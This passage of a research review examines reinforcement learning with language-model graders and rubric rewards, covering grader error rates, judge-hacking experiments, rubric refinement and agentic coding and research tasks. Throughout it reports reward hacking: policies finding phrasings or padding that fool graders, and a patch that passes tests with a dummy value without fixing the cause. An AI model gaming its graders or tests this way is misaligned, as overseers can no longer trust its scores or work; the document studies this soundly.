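Suppose that 5% of a policy's answers meet a criterion, and the grader accepts 95% of those answers and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 meet the criterion, and the grader accepts 47.5 of them on average. It also wrongly accepts 95 of the other 950. Only 47.5 of the 142.5 accepted answers, or one third, meet the criterion.

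If a share $p$ of answers meets the criterion, and the grader accepts a share $t$ of those and a share $a$ of the others, the deserved share of the credit is

$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,a}$$

With $t$ fixed at 95% and $a$ at 10%, the picture changes as the policy improves.

| Answers that meet the criterion | Answers the grader accepts | Accepted answers that deserve it | Rejected answers that deserve it |
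|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.3% | 33.3% | 99.7% |
| 20% | 27.0% | 70.4% | 98.6% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| 80% | 78.0% | 97.4% | 81.8% |
| 95% | 90.8% | 99.4% | 48.6% |

With sixteen answers to a prompt, about 44% of groups contain no answer that meets the criterion, so any credit the grader gives in those groups is a mistake. But random mistakes cancel out over many groups, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) works out when this is enough for GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards. If the grader accepts good answers more often than bad ones, training moves towards correct answers, though more slowly than with a perfect grader. If it accepts both equally often, the policy drifts, and if it accepts bad answers more often, training moves towards wrong answers.

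The bottom row of the table shows a different limit. Once 95% of answers meet the criterion, about half of the answers the grader rejects are good, so the few remaining score differences are mostly noise and the model can learn little more from the criterion.

All of this assumes constant error rates, but Gupta and Joshi note that the rates change if the policy learns to trigger a systematic error. Suppose the policy finds a phrasing that raises the grader's false acceptances from 10% to 50%, while only 5% of its answers meet the criterion. The grader now accepts about 52% of the answers, nearly the same share as for a policy that doesn't exploit the grader and meets the criterion half the time, but only 9% of the accepted answers meet the criterion.

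### Training without sight of the answer key

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how far real error rates move on GSM8K word problems. The grader read a problem and a solution and gave the probability that the final answer was correct, which was used as the reward. The grader never saw the answer key, but Wang used it to track true accuracy throughout.

Wang trained two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, in 12 pairings with graders of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The graders accepted more and more answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded this, but average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12. The table shows four runs of the larger policy, with false acceptances measured at a cut-off where the grader initially accepted 80% of the correct solutions.

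| Source of reward | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56% | 98% | 61% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36% | 78% | 61% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 54% | 61% | 61% |
| Answer key | – | – | 61% | 65% |

The fixed 10% in the worked example was therefore too low. Even the best grader in the table ended up accepting more than half of the wrong answers. One wrong solution added 5, 8 and 28 pictures and got 31 instead of 41. Its earlier steps were all correct, and the 7-billion-parameter grader gave it a score of 0.82.

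The run with the answer key tested whether the training recipe was too short. On 500 new problems, true rewards raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so its lack of improvement with a language-model grader came from the grader. The smaller policy showed no detectable gain even with true rewards, so its flat results are weak evidence about graders. For the larger policy, the difference between true rewards and a language-model grader is real but modest. Individual runs with a language-model grader gained up to 8.5 points, and Wang does not exclude small average gains.

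Wang also found that scoring only sampled answers can overstate progress. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter grader, the larger policy's randomly sampled answers were right 23 points more often, but its most probable answer was hardly more accurate than before. Training had made the policy sample its most probable answers more often, which is useful but adds no new ability.

Wang's results are weak evidence against the common expectation that reward hacking depends on the gap in ability between grader and policy. In two comparisons planned in advance, the grader with the larger advantage over its policy was fooled sooner, in one case 3.5 times sooner. How thoroughly a policy eventually fooled its grader tracked how well the grader could initially tell right solutions from wrong ones. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally, and only one included a grader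 smaller than its policy. Still, a developer should test how well a grader separates good answers from bad ones among those the policy writes, since a larger model may not do this better. The medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues fit this advice, because the weak grader's mistakes multiplied during training and the strong grader's did not.

These graders had no rubric, so they had to decide for themselves whether 31 was right. A criterion reading "the final answer is 41" would have turned the run into ordinary training with verifiable rewards. The experiment resembles grading with criteria such as "the explanation is accurate", where the grader must supply the knowledge.

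### What the policy takes to new questions

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested what a policy learns from its grader that carries over to questions it never trained on. In 814 runs, Yue and Vance trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5, so guessing had a higher expected reward only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. The graders included an answer key, several open models of about the policy's size, Anthropic's much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and a judge that could see the reference answer.

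A policy might learn from a knowledgeable grader which of its answers to trust. Yue and Vance compared each trained model with a simple rule: the untrained model answers every question 32 times and abstains where its answers agree least, at the same rate as the trained model. On a scale of 0 to 100, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule on average. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and those trained with the reference-reading judge scored 1.0 above, but neither lead is distinguishable from zero.

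The trained models corrected a few answers. With the three graders that knew the answers, 1.5 to 2.0% of answers changed from wrong to right, and 1.1 to 1.5% changed from right to wrong. But a model trained on its own majority vote, with no outside knowledge, also corrected 0.8%. The graders' knowledge therefore accounts for corrections to about 1% of answers. Yue and Vance explain that a reward can only select among answers the model already gives, and that the grader is not available when the model answers a new question.

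A fault in one grader spread much further than the training questions that the grader misjudged. One set of 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, and a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. The judge gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being right for the Roman Republic, but Yue and Vance had set its threshold above 98% so that Llama would learn to abstain. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 former-state capitals that it could name before, none of which had appeared in training. It still answered questions about present-day states.

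To check the cause, Yue and Vance changed only the twelve verdicts by hand. When the grader accepted all twelve answers, Llama refused 5% of the unseen capitals, and when it rejected all twelve, Llama refused 90%. This grader was no stricter overall than the answer key. Llama hadn't forgotten the capitals either, because it gave 94% of the refused ones correctly once the researchers blocked the phrase "I don't know". A majority vote of five judges caused the same kind of loss, since the judges rejected the same answers. The loss was not visible in overall accuracy or the abstention rate.

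Llama also refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. A policy can therefore end up worse than its grader, as well as equal or better, by turning a slight tendency in the verdicts into a general rule.

Yue and Vance tested single verdicts on factual questions, without rubrics, and state that they did not test open-ended writing. Their one test on another task, refusing requests, was inconclusive. Grading with the answer key passed on no more knowledge than grading with the judges, so the result reflects factual recall rather than a weakness of language-model graders. Facts such as capitals have to be learned one at a time, but a method that solves one equation may solve others.

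The policy probably learns little about other prompts from a criterion that states a fact about one prompt, such as a dose. A requirement that recurs across thousands of rubrics, such as a structure, a disclaimer or a level of detail, should carry over easily to new prompts. In all eight of Yue and Vance's runs, a grader that favoured long answers made answers to new questions longer. The legal results in *QUBRIC* look similar, in that drafting improved much more than case analysis. If a grader repeatedly rejects correct answers of one type, such as those that advise against treatment, the policy might stop giving such advice anywhere. Nobody has tested this with rubrics.

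The scores can also carry preferences unrelated to the task. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave a judge a preference for an animal, such as elephants, through instructions or fine-tuning. The judge scored the policy's lists of invented words or numbers by the probability it assigned to them. The policy never saw the judge's instructions, but after 80 steps its preferences had moved towards the judge's animal, relative to a run whose judge preferred a different one. Kim and Choi established this in 17 of 48 combinations of model, animals and type of list.

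The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judges came from another model family. The reward was also quite unlike a rubric, since a criterion about a dose leaves much less room for a hidden preference than the overall probability of a text does. The finding is most relevant where a model grades itself, as in Kimi K2 and in a co-scientist study covered in the next section.

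### A grader smaller than the policy

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct example of a small grader training a larger policy. It used Qwen3-1.7B as the grader and Qwen3-4B-Base as the policy.

They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, because the small model's written verdicts were poor. The small model reads the prompt, the answer and one criterion, and the probe turns its activations at the last token into a probability that the answer meets the criterion. They trained the probe on GPT-4o's verdicts for 500 answers, which cost about $2.43, and left the small model unchanged.

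On a test set of science answers, the small model's written verdicts scored 0.443 for agreement with GPT-4o (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect), while the probe scored 0.835. Out of 4,518 decisions, 33.0% were correct only with the probe and 7.8% only with the written verdict. This is good evidence that judging can be easier than producing text, because the model had information about the answer's quality that its written verdicts did not reflect. The comparison of grading formats by Zhang and colleagues also supports this. Their weaker grader did best when it gave its verdict before its explanation, possibly because a bad explanation leads to a bad verdict.

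Xie and colleagues then trained the policy by GRPO with different graders, and GPT-4o scored the resulting policies against science rubrics.

| Grader in training | Policy's final score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.232 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, probe | 0.562 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, probe | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-8B, probe | 0.506 |
| Qwen3-8B, written verdicts | 0.594 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter probe trained the best policy, and its grading took less than a tenth of the time the 8-billion-parameter model took to grade with written verdicts. The larger probes agreed slightly better with GPT-4o on fixed answers but trained worse policies. Xie and colleagues suspect that the larger probes gave many answers nearly the same extreme score, which left GRPO fewer differences to learn from.

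The trained policy learned more than how to get credit from its grader. In a blind audit, people preferred its answer to the starting model's in 72 of 100 pairs. GPT-4o preferred it in 80 of the same pairs. Its score on GPQA-Diamond also rose from 33.5% to 38.8%, about ten more correct answers, though scores varied by a few points with the order of the options.

The audit doesn't establish, however, that the policy became better than its grader. The judges were members of the research team, and the opponent was a base model that nobody had trained to answer users, a low bar. The probe had learned from GPT-4o's verdicts, so GPT-4o effectively set the standard in training and then did the scoring. The policy was larger than its grader, but Xie and colleagues did not compare its answers with answers from GPT-4o or even the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The probe was also less reliable on answers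 from unfamiliar models. Its agreement fell to 0.741 on answers from Mistral and OLMo models, and a policy's answers become less familiar to the probe as the policy trains.

### Excellent answers and merely good ones

As a policy improves, most of its answers eventually become good, and the grader then has to tell the excellent ones from the rest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that mistakes in grading these top answers determine how much training can improve the policy.

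Their argument starts from the trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the starting model. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ the grader's score and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for drifting, the best policy under that trade-off is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the probability of each answer by an exponential of its score. As $\beta$ shrinks, the optimisation gets stronger and nearly all the probability moves to the answers that the grader scores highest. The grader's errors on the answers it scores lowest hardly matter, because the policy will soon stop producing them.

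To quantify this, they spread the true quality of the starting model's answers evenly between 0 and 1, so that an answer of quality 0.8 beats 80% of what the starting model writes. Let $q(u)$ be the true quality of an answer that the grader scores $u$. The average quality after training is then

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

The table applies this formula to a perfect grader, a grader that ranks the worst 40% of answers in reverse order, and a grader that ranks the best 40% in reverse order.

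| Strength of optimisation (1/β) | Perfect grader | Worst 40% reversed | Best 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

The grader that misranks bad answers is almost as useful as a perfect one. With the grader that misranks good answers, quality rises at first, peaks near 0.70 and then falls towards 0.60. This matches the runs where an independent evaluator's score rose and then fell, but here the decline happens without any exploit by the policy, because the grader can't order the best answers. This simplified model only reweights answers that the starting model already writes, and it assumes that the grader's mistakes depend only on quality. Exploits of particular phrasings would be an additional problem.

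Rubrics are prone to this problem because two strong answers often meet all the same criteria and tie. In *Chasing the Tail*, GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics from the prompt alone. These rubrics picked the answer that GPT-4.1 itself preferred in 66.2% of pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, so 40.3% doesn't mean the rubrics did worse than chance.

The proposed remedy is to have a model compare the two highest-scoring answers to a prompt and add what distinguishes them to the rubric. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until the model added a criterion, met by only one of them, that the answer must say the patient needed urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The researchers used these rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base on medical prompts, then measured how often GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to those of Qwen3-8B, the finished version of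 the same model.

| Training | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of strong answers | 25.8% | 0.300 |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined on one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined on one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined on four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Refined on four varied pairs of great answers | 34.4% | 0.351 |

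The "good" answers came from a small Gemini model and the "great" ones from a much stronger one. The improvement came from the great answers, which supports the argument. In longer runs, policies trained on the unrefined rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained on the best refined rubrics kept their scores up for much longer before declining. Accuracy on strong answers also rose, but only to 49.2% at best. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. This deliberate choice removes disagreement between the two roles, but it means the win rates measure GPT-4.1's preferences. Even the best policy lost about two thirds of its comparisons with a model of its own size.

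The table of the imperfect grader and the theory in *Chasing the Tail* describe the same run at different stages. Early on, the policy's answers still differ on the obvious criteria, so a mediocre grader is good enough. Later, the policy meets those criteria almost every time, and the remaining differences are the ones a weak grader judges worst.

### Borrowing a stronger evaluator's judgement

Someone who can see those differences could write them down for the weak grader. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much of a strong evaluator's judgement this method transfers to the grader. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for a human expert. They also trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for AI alignment experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In both cases the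 grader during training was the same model as the policy, so the two started at the same level.

Ye and Benton used the gain from training directly on the expert's scores as the target. That training took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. For each method that needed fewer, they report the share of this gain it achieved.

| Grader in training | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
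|---|---|---|
| Policy's own model, plain prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Same model with rubrics from the expert | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Same model, fine-tuned on the expert's written feedback | 80–100% | 100% |

To write a rubric, the expert model looked at ten of the policy's answers, its own written assessments of them and the weak grader's assessments, so it could see where the weak grader went wrong and explain what to look for and how to weigh it. Ye and Benton generated many such rubrics and kept those under which the weak grader's scores correlated best with the expert's. They trained the policy until a sample of expert scores showed quality falling, then generated new rubrics from its latest answers and continued.

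For the stories, rubrics raised the share of the gain from 8% to as much as 35%, using about a fiftieth of the expert judgements. This is the clearest demonstration that written criteria can transfer a strong evaluator's judgement to a weak grader. But nearly all of the improvement came in the first round. After that the policy had adapted to the grader, and new wording did little to correct it. Rubrics written separately for each prompt from a handful of expert assessments hardly helped. For the research plans, rubrics did no better than the plain prompt. Ye and Benton suggest that a more capable grader gains less from explicit guidance.

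A rubric can apparently specify what a grader should look for without enabling the grader to recognize it. Fine-tuning helped more because it changed the grader itself. The weak model learned to reproduce the expert's written assessments, and every few hundred steps it received new assessments of the current policy's answers. When the grader learned only the expert's numerical scores for the stories, without the explanations, the policy began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update.

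*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) also found that it helps to have the grader change with the policy. On four benchmarks of open-ended requests, with GPT-4.1 as evaluator, a policy trained this way scored 3.4 to 13.0 points higher than one trained on fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model.

Fine-tuning the grader let a policy improve well beyond what its original grader could reward, so the original grader does not set a fixed ceiling. But in Ye and Benton's runs, the expert's judgement had to come from a stronger model, which also scored the final answers. They ran each method only once or twice, and no person took part in scoring the stories or plans. Strong evaluators also have blind spots, and Liu and colleagues found that policies learned to get high marks from gpt-oss-120b for useless answers. On prompts where no available person or model can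 tell an excellent answer from a good one, neither a rubric nor fine-tuning can teach the grader to do so.

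## Evidence from research reports and agentic tasks

Long tasks are harder to grade than a single medical answer. An agent, a language model that works in steps and uses tools such as a search engine or a code editor, may take dozens of actions before it delivers a report or a software fix. A reader often can't tell whether the findings are right without repeating part of the work. Code is an exception because a program can run it and check the result. Researchers can therefore compare a rubric grader's verdicts on code with a real verifier's, which is impossible for most reports.

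### Rubric scores compared with software tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. An agent receives a description of the problem and the project's code, and has to write a patch, a set of edits that fixes the problem. The patch succeeds if the hidden tests that failed before it now pass and the ones that passed before still pass.

Running those tests requires a working copy of each project, which is costly at scale. At Scale AI, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, tried to score patches without running any code:

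1. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the project's code as it was before the fix. It has 30 turns to search and read files, and it can't see the hidden tests or the real fix.
2. The agent writes a rubric with weights from 1 to 3. The criteria fall into four groups: whether the edits are minimal and sufficient, whether they meet the stated requirements, whether the patch avoids cheating (for example by weakening tests), and whether the code should run properly.
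3. GPT-5 reads the problem, the patch and the rubric, and marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is the usual weighted share of criteria met.

The rubric author writes more concrete criteria when it can explore the code. With only the problem description, it required a patch to modify the file that generates the HTML for keyboard shortcuts. After searching the project, it named the class and the file. GPT-5 can check the more specific criterion by reading the patch, much as a grader can check whether an answer gives a dose of 150 mEq.

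Raghavendra and colleagues compared the rubric scores of Qwen3-32B's patches with whether the patches passed the hidden tests, and found a ROC-AUC of 0.886. This is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The figure appears to pool patches from all the problems. If so, it may partly reflect higher scores on easy problems than on hard ones, but GRPO needs scores that rank patches for the same problem.

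A second experiment tests that ranking. Two models each wrote 16 patches per problem, and each method picked one of the 16. The table shows how often the chosen patch passed the hidden tests.

| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests that an agent wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to an agent's own patch | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5 without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
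| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| The real hidden tests | 51.4% | 65.6% |

For Qwen3-Coder, the rubric closed 56% of the gap between random choice and the real tests, while GPT-5 without a rubric closed 41%. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a strong judge, and the rubric added a smaller but useful amount. The rubric's benefit depended on exploring the code. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote rubrics from the problem description alone, the result for Qwen3-32B fell by 4.0 points, to slightly below that of GPT-5 without a rubric.

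### Disagreements between rubrics and tests

Some patches passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. On a sample of 100 problems, GPT-5 sorted the criteria that these patches failed and classed 54% as useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual input. It classed the other 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or mistaken. In one case, a plotting library crashed because one part of the code passed an empty value to another. Qwen3-32B's patch returned a dummy box of zero size when that happened, which passed the tests without fixing the cause.

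Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues write in *Agentic Rubrics* (2026), a summary on Scale AI's website, that rubrics are "often right" when they disagree with the tests. That is generous for 54%, especially since GPT-5 had also graded the patches. The human developers' fixes averaged only 0.82 on Claude Sonnet 4.5's rubrics, mainly because some criteria required the edit to be in a different place. A policy trained on these scores would sometimes lose reward for a correct fix.

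SWE-bench Verified also has flaws. OpenAI, which introduced the benchmark in 2024, published an audit in February 2026 of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, and frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks, rated the benchmark flawed in September 2026. Some of the patches that counted as failures were therefore probably correct, which would make the rubrics look worse than they are. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 may remember some of the real fixes, which would help it write good criteria for these projects but not for new ones.

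Choosing among finished patches is also a much easier test of the scores than training on them. The models that wrote the patches had never received a reward from GPT-5, so they had not been trained to write patches that would mislead it. Failing patches usually scored well on the criteria against cheating, as one would expect when cheating earns no reward. Raghavendra and colleagues leave training on the scores to future work and name reward hacking as one of the difficulties.

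### Criteria that follow the agent's searches

A rubric author faces a further problem with research reports, because the agent may find things that the author doesn't know. *DR Tulu* describes a way to turn those findings into criteria. Its agent, DR Tulu-8B, searches the web and a database of scientific papers, then writes a long answer with citations. The researchers, mostly from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate about 16,000 search sessions, most of them by GPT-5. They then trained it by GRPO on about 9,000 questions that call for long answers. The rubrics change during this second stage:

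1. Before training, the code searches for the question itself, and a language model writes the first criteria from the results. These criteria stay in the rubric throughout.
2. At each training step, the agent answers the question several times and does its own searches each time.
3. GPT-4.1 reads all the answers, the pages behind them and the current rubric, then proposes up to five new criteria. Some reward a fact or strength that only the better answers contain, and others penalise a bad habit.
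4. GPT-4.1-mini scores each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and GRPO updates the agent.
5. The code discards any new criterion on which all the answers scored the same. It ranks the rest by how much the scores varied and keeps the top ones, up to a fixed number.

The last step keeps the criteria that GRPO can learn from. But scores also vary when GPT-4.1-mini applies a vague criterion inconsistently, and the code can't separate this variation from real differences in quality.

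Searching made the criteria more specific. Only 22% of the criteria a model wrote from memory stated a fact the answer should contain, compared with 56% of the first search-based criteria and 52% of those added during training. The rest named a topic, so an answer could earn credit just by mentioning it.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B repeatedly on one request, for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model answers from documents it has looked up. Some answers turned into Python code, a habit that Shao and colleagues had seen in Qwen models. GPT-4.1 responded with criteria against irrelevant code, and such answers became rarer than in a run with a fixed rubric. GPT-4.1 looks for new exploits at every step, whereas Karpathy's cycle of repairs needs a developer to notice them. However, it can catch only the exploits it recognises as faults.

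### Where DR Tulu's gains came from

The researchers tested the agent on four benchmarks: ScholarQA-CS2, which covers questions about scientific literature and also scores citations; ResearchQA, which covers research questions; DeepResearchBench, which covers general topics; and HealthBench. On all four, people wrote or checked the criteria, and language models other than the training grader applied them. HealthBench may not be fully independent of the training setup, because its usual evaluator is GPT-4.1, the model that wrote the training criteria.

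| Stage | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 |
| After imitation | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 |
| 1,000 steps of rubric training, GPT models as graders | 85.8 | 42.2 | 70.2 | 40.1 |
| 1,000 steps of rubric training, Qwen3-8B as grader | 85.3 | 39.7 | 69.2 | 39.1 |
| Final model | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 |

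Imitating GPT-5 produced about two thirds of the total improvement. Rubric training then added 6.4 to 16.0 points per benchmark. In the first 1,000 steps, most of its gain was on ScholarQA-CS2, and the other three benchmarks rose by only 1.1 to 4.1 points.

*DR Tulu* reports an average score of 65.6 across four benchmarks, slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's Deep Research. The lead comes entirely from ScholarQA-CS2, and OpenAI's system scored 1.0 to 3.5 points higher on the other three. The results for OpenAI's system on HealthBench and ResearchQA come from samples of only 100 questions because each answer was expensive. DR Tulu's average is still a strong result for an eight-billion-parameter model that costs about a thousandth as much per question.

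The gain from rubric training is more convincing here than in most studies because the study includes a random-reward run, a control that RubricHub and Health-SCORE lack, and trains for much longer than most rubric experiments. Training with either fixed or changing rubrics scored higher than training with random rewards. Some runs continued for 4,000 steps, and scores that had looked flat early on, such as those on DeepResearchBench, later improved. Changing the rubrics during training added up to 2 points over fixed search-based rubrics, and the difference grew with time. This is some of the best evidence that a rubric reward can stay useful in a long run, though all these scores also come from rubrics.

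The run in which Qwen3-8B wrote the rubrics and did the grading bears on whether an agent can become better than its grader, because the agent also started from Qwen3-8B. The researchers conclude that the method doesn't need a stronger judge. The 13.0-point gain on ScholarQA-CS2 supports this. But after 1,000 steps, scores on the other benchmarks had risen by 1.6, 0.7 and 0.1 points, leaving little improvement to compare.

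The researchers also found that reward and benchmark scores usually rose together within a single run, but the runs with the highest training reward didn't always score best on the benchmarks. They suspect that the agent had adapted to preferences of the training grader that other judges don't share.

### A model that grades its own research plans

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, a study led from Meta, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had human experts judge the results. The task is to write a plan for a research goal, such as designing a system that keeps the instructions for software tools up to date. Testing each plan would be slow and expensive, and in medicine it could be dangerous, so Goel and colleagues took their rubric criteria from published papers.

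Llama-4-Maverick extracted up to three research goals from each paper, along with 15 criteria and a reference plan for each goal. Claude Sonnet 4 then kept the ten best criteria for each goal and the best goal from each paper. For the tool-instructions goal, half of the criteria repeat requirements from the goal, such as full automation. The other half describe features of the paper's method that the goal doesn't mention, such as a rule for when to stop revising. The machine learning part of the data contains 6,872 training goals.

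The policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and a frozen copy of the same model graded its plans. Only the grader received the criteria and the reference plan. It also checked each plan against seven general guidelines, including whether the plan was specific, free of overlooked flaws, and no more costly than necessary. A criterion counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of these guidelines. Early plans grew very long, so Goel and colleagues set a limit of 750 words and subtracted 1 from the reward of any plan that exceeded it. The policy could still reason at any length before writing the plan.

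Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair and had 45 minutes for each judgement.

| Question | Preferred the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which investigates more thoroughly? | 72.5% |
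| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

This is the best evidence so far that a rubric reward can improve work as independent people judge it. When all three experts agreed on a pair, the trained model won 31 times and lost twice. The improvement was modest, from 7.31 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale. This result contrasts with the medical study by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which a rubric-free panel preferred the untrained model. The word limit may explain part of the difference, because it kept the policy from earning credit by adding paragraphs.

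The guidelines told the grader to penalise vague plans and unnecessary complexity, yet the trained plans were less clear and less feasible. Naming a quality in the rubric was therefore not enough to improve it, apparently because Qwen3-30B was a poor judge of it. Efficiency scores during training point to the same problem. A copy of the policy gave the plans rising scores, while Claude Sonnet 4, which Goel and colleagues used as a stronger evaluator, gave them falling ones.

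The overall scores also diverged after about step 120, when the copy's marks kept rising but Claude Sonnet 4's stopped following them. The later plans contained superfluous details that may have fooled the smaller grader. Goel and colleagues chose the model from step 100, so the experts saw plans from before the divergence. Goel and colleagues point out that a developer training a frontier model would have no stronger evaluator and would need human experts to decide when to stop training.

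They also tested plans for medical research and for recent papers in eight other subject areas, with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as evaluators. The relative gains were 12 to 22% according to the abstract, but 10 to 15% according to the results section. This result is less independent than the experts' judgement because the evaluators applied the same kind of extracted criteria, and Claude Sonnet 4 had selected those criteria. On the machine learning plans, the evaluators' majority verdict agreed only weakly with the experts', with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297.

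Training on one subject helped in others. The model trained on medical goals improved by 15% on machine learning goals, and did better on the general collection of papers than the model trained on that collection. It can't have learned much machine learning from medical papers, so it more likely learned what a thorough plan looks like. Goel and colleagues suggest that the training may bring out abilities the model already had.

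### A developer's result on tool use

Scale AI reported a smaller experiment on its website. In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on 3,000 tasks that require several tools, such as calendars, customer databases and email. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the agent's tool calls and their results, and the reward was the share of essential criteria it marked as met. On MCP Atlas, a Scale benchmark for this kind of work, the share of criteria met rose from 23.5% to 30.4%, and the share of tasks on which the agent met at least half of the criteria rose from 15.8% to 31.9%.

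The second figure doubled, and the company gives it more prominence, but it counts tasks that cross a threshold. It can double with a small average gain if many tasks move from just under half to just over half, and the average gain here is 6.9 points. Dumitru and colleagues don't report a comparison run with a different reward, so the improvement could come partly from practice with the tools. Scale also sells training data of this kind. The reported changes in behaviour are plausible, though. The trained agent repeated fewer calls and learned to end a task instead of continuing until it ran out of turns.

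One published run shows what a criterion about steps can miss. A user wanted to know, among other things, who had written the first comment on the billing ticket resolved earliest, and when that person had last logged in. The agent opened ticket 46 instead of the correct one, ticket 48, then found the comment's author and looked up the last login. It then searched for customer satisfaction data in a stock-market tool, and its final answer wrongly said that billing tickets had fallen by 100%. This run would satisfy a criterion that only required the agent to look up the comment's author and the login date. A criterion that named ticket 48 would catch the mistake, but whoever wrote it would need to know the right ticket.

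### Judges that never saw the rubric

Bansal, Amer and colleagues used a more independent check in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (October 2026), a study from the investment company Vanguard. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to rewrite a user's question as a better search query. A fixed search system then fetched passages, and another fixed model wrote the answer from them.

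Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their marks. Bansal and colleagues condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria: keeping the user's intent (0.35), keeping the important names and dates (0.25), adding specific search terms (0.25), and being a clean single query (0.15). A language model scored each query from 0 to 2 on each. The full reward combined this rubric score $R_{\text{rubric}}$ with a score $R_{\text{search}}$ that a program computed:

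$$R = a\,R_{\text{search}} + (1 - a)\,R_{\text{rubric}}$$

The program checked whether the fetched passages contained the known answer and how high they ranked, and lowered the score of queries that were badly formed or had dropped the question's key words. The weight $a$ was 0.85, 0.70 or 0.55 in different runs, and the table shows the run with 0.85. The second column gives the share of test questions with the answer in one of the first three passages, and the third gives the share of eight-query groups whose rewards differed at all before training.

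| Reward | Answer found in first three passages | Groups with differing rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None (original question, no rewriting) | 71.9% | – |
| Answer found or not found | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Program score only | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Program score and rubric | 74.0% | 44.6% |

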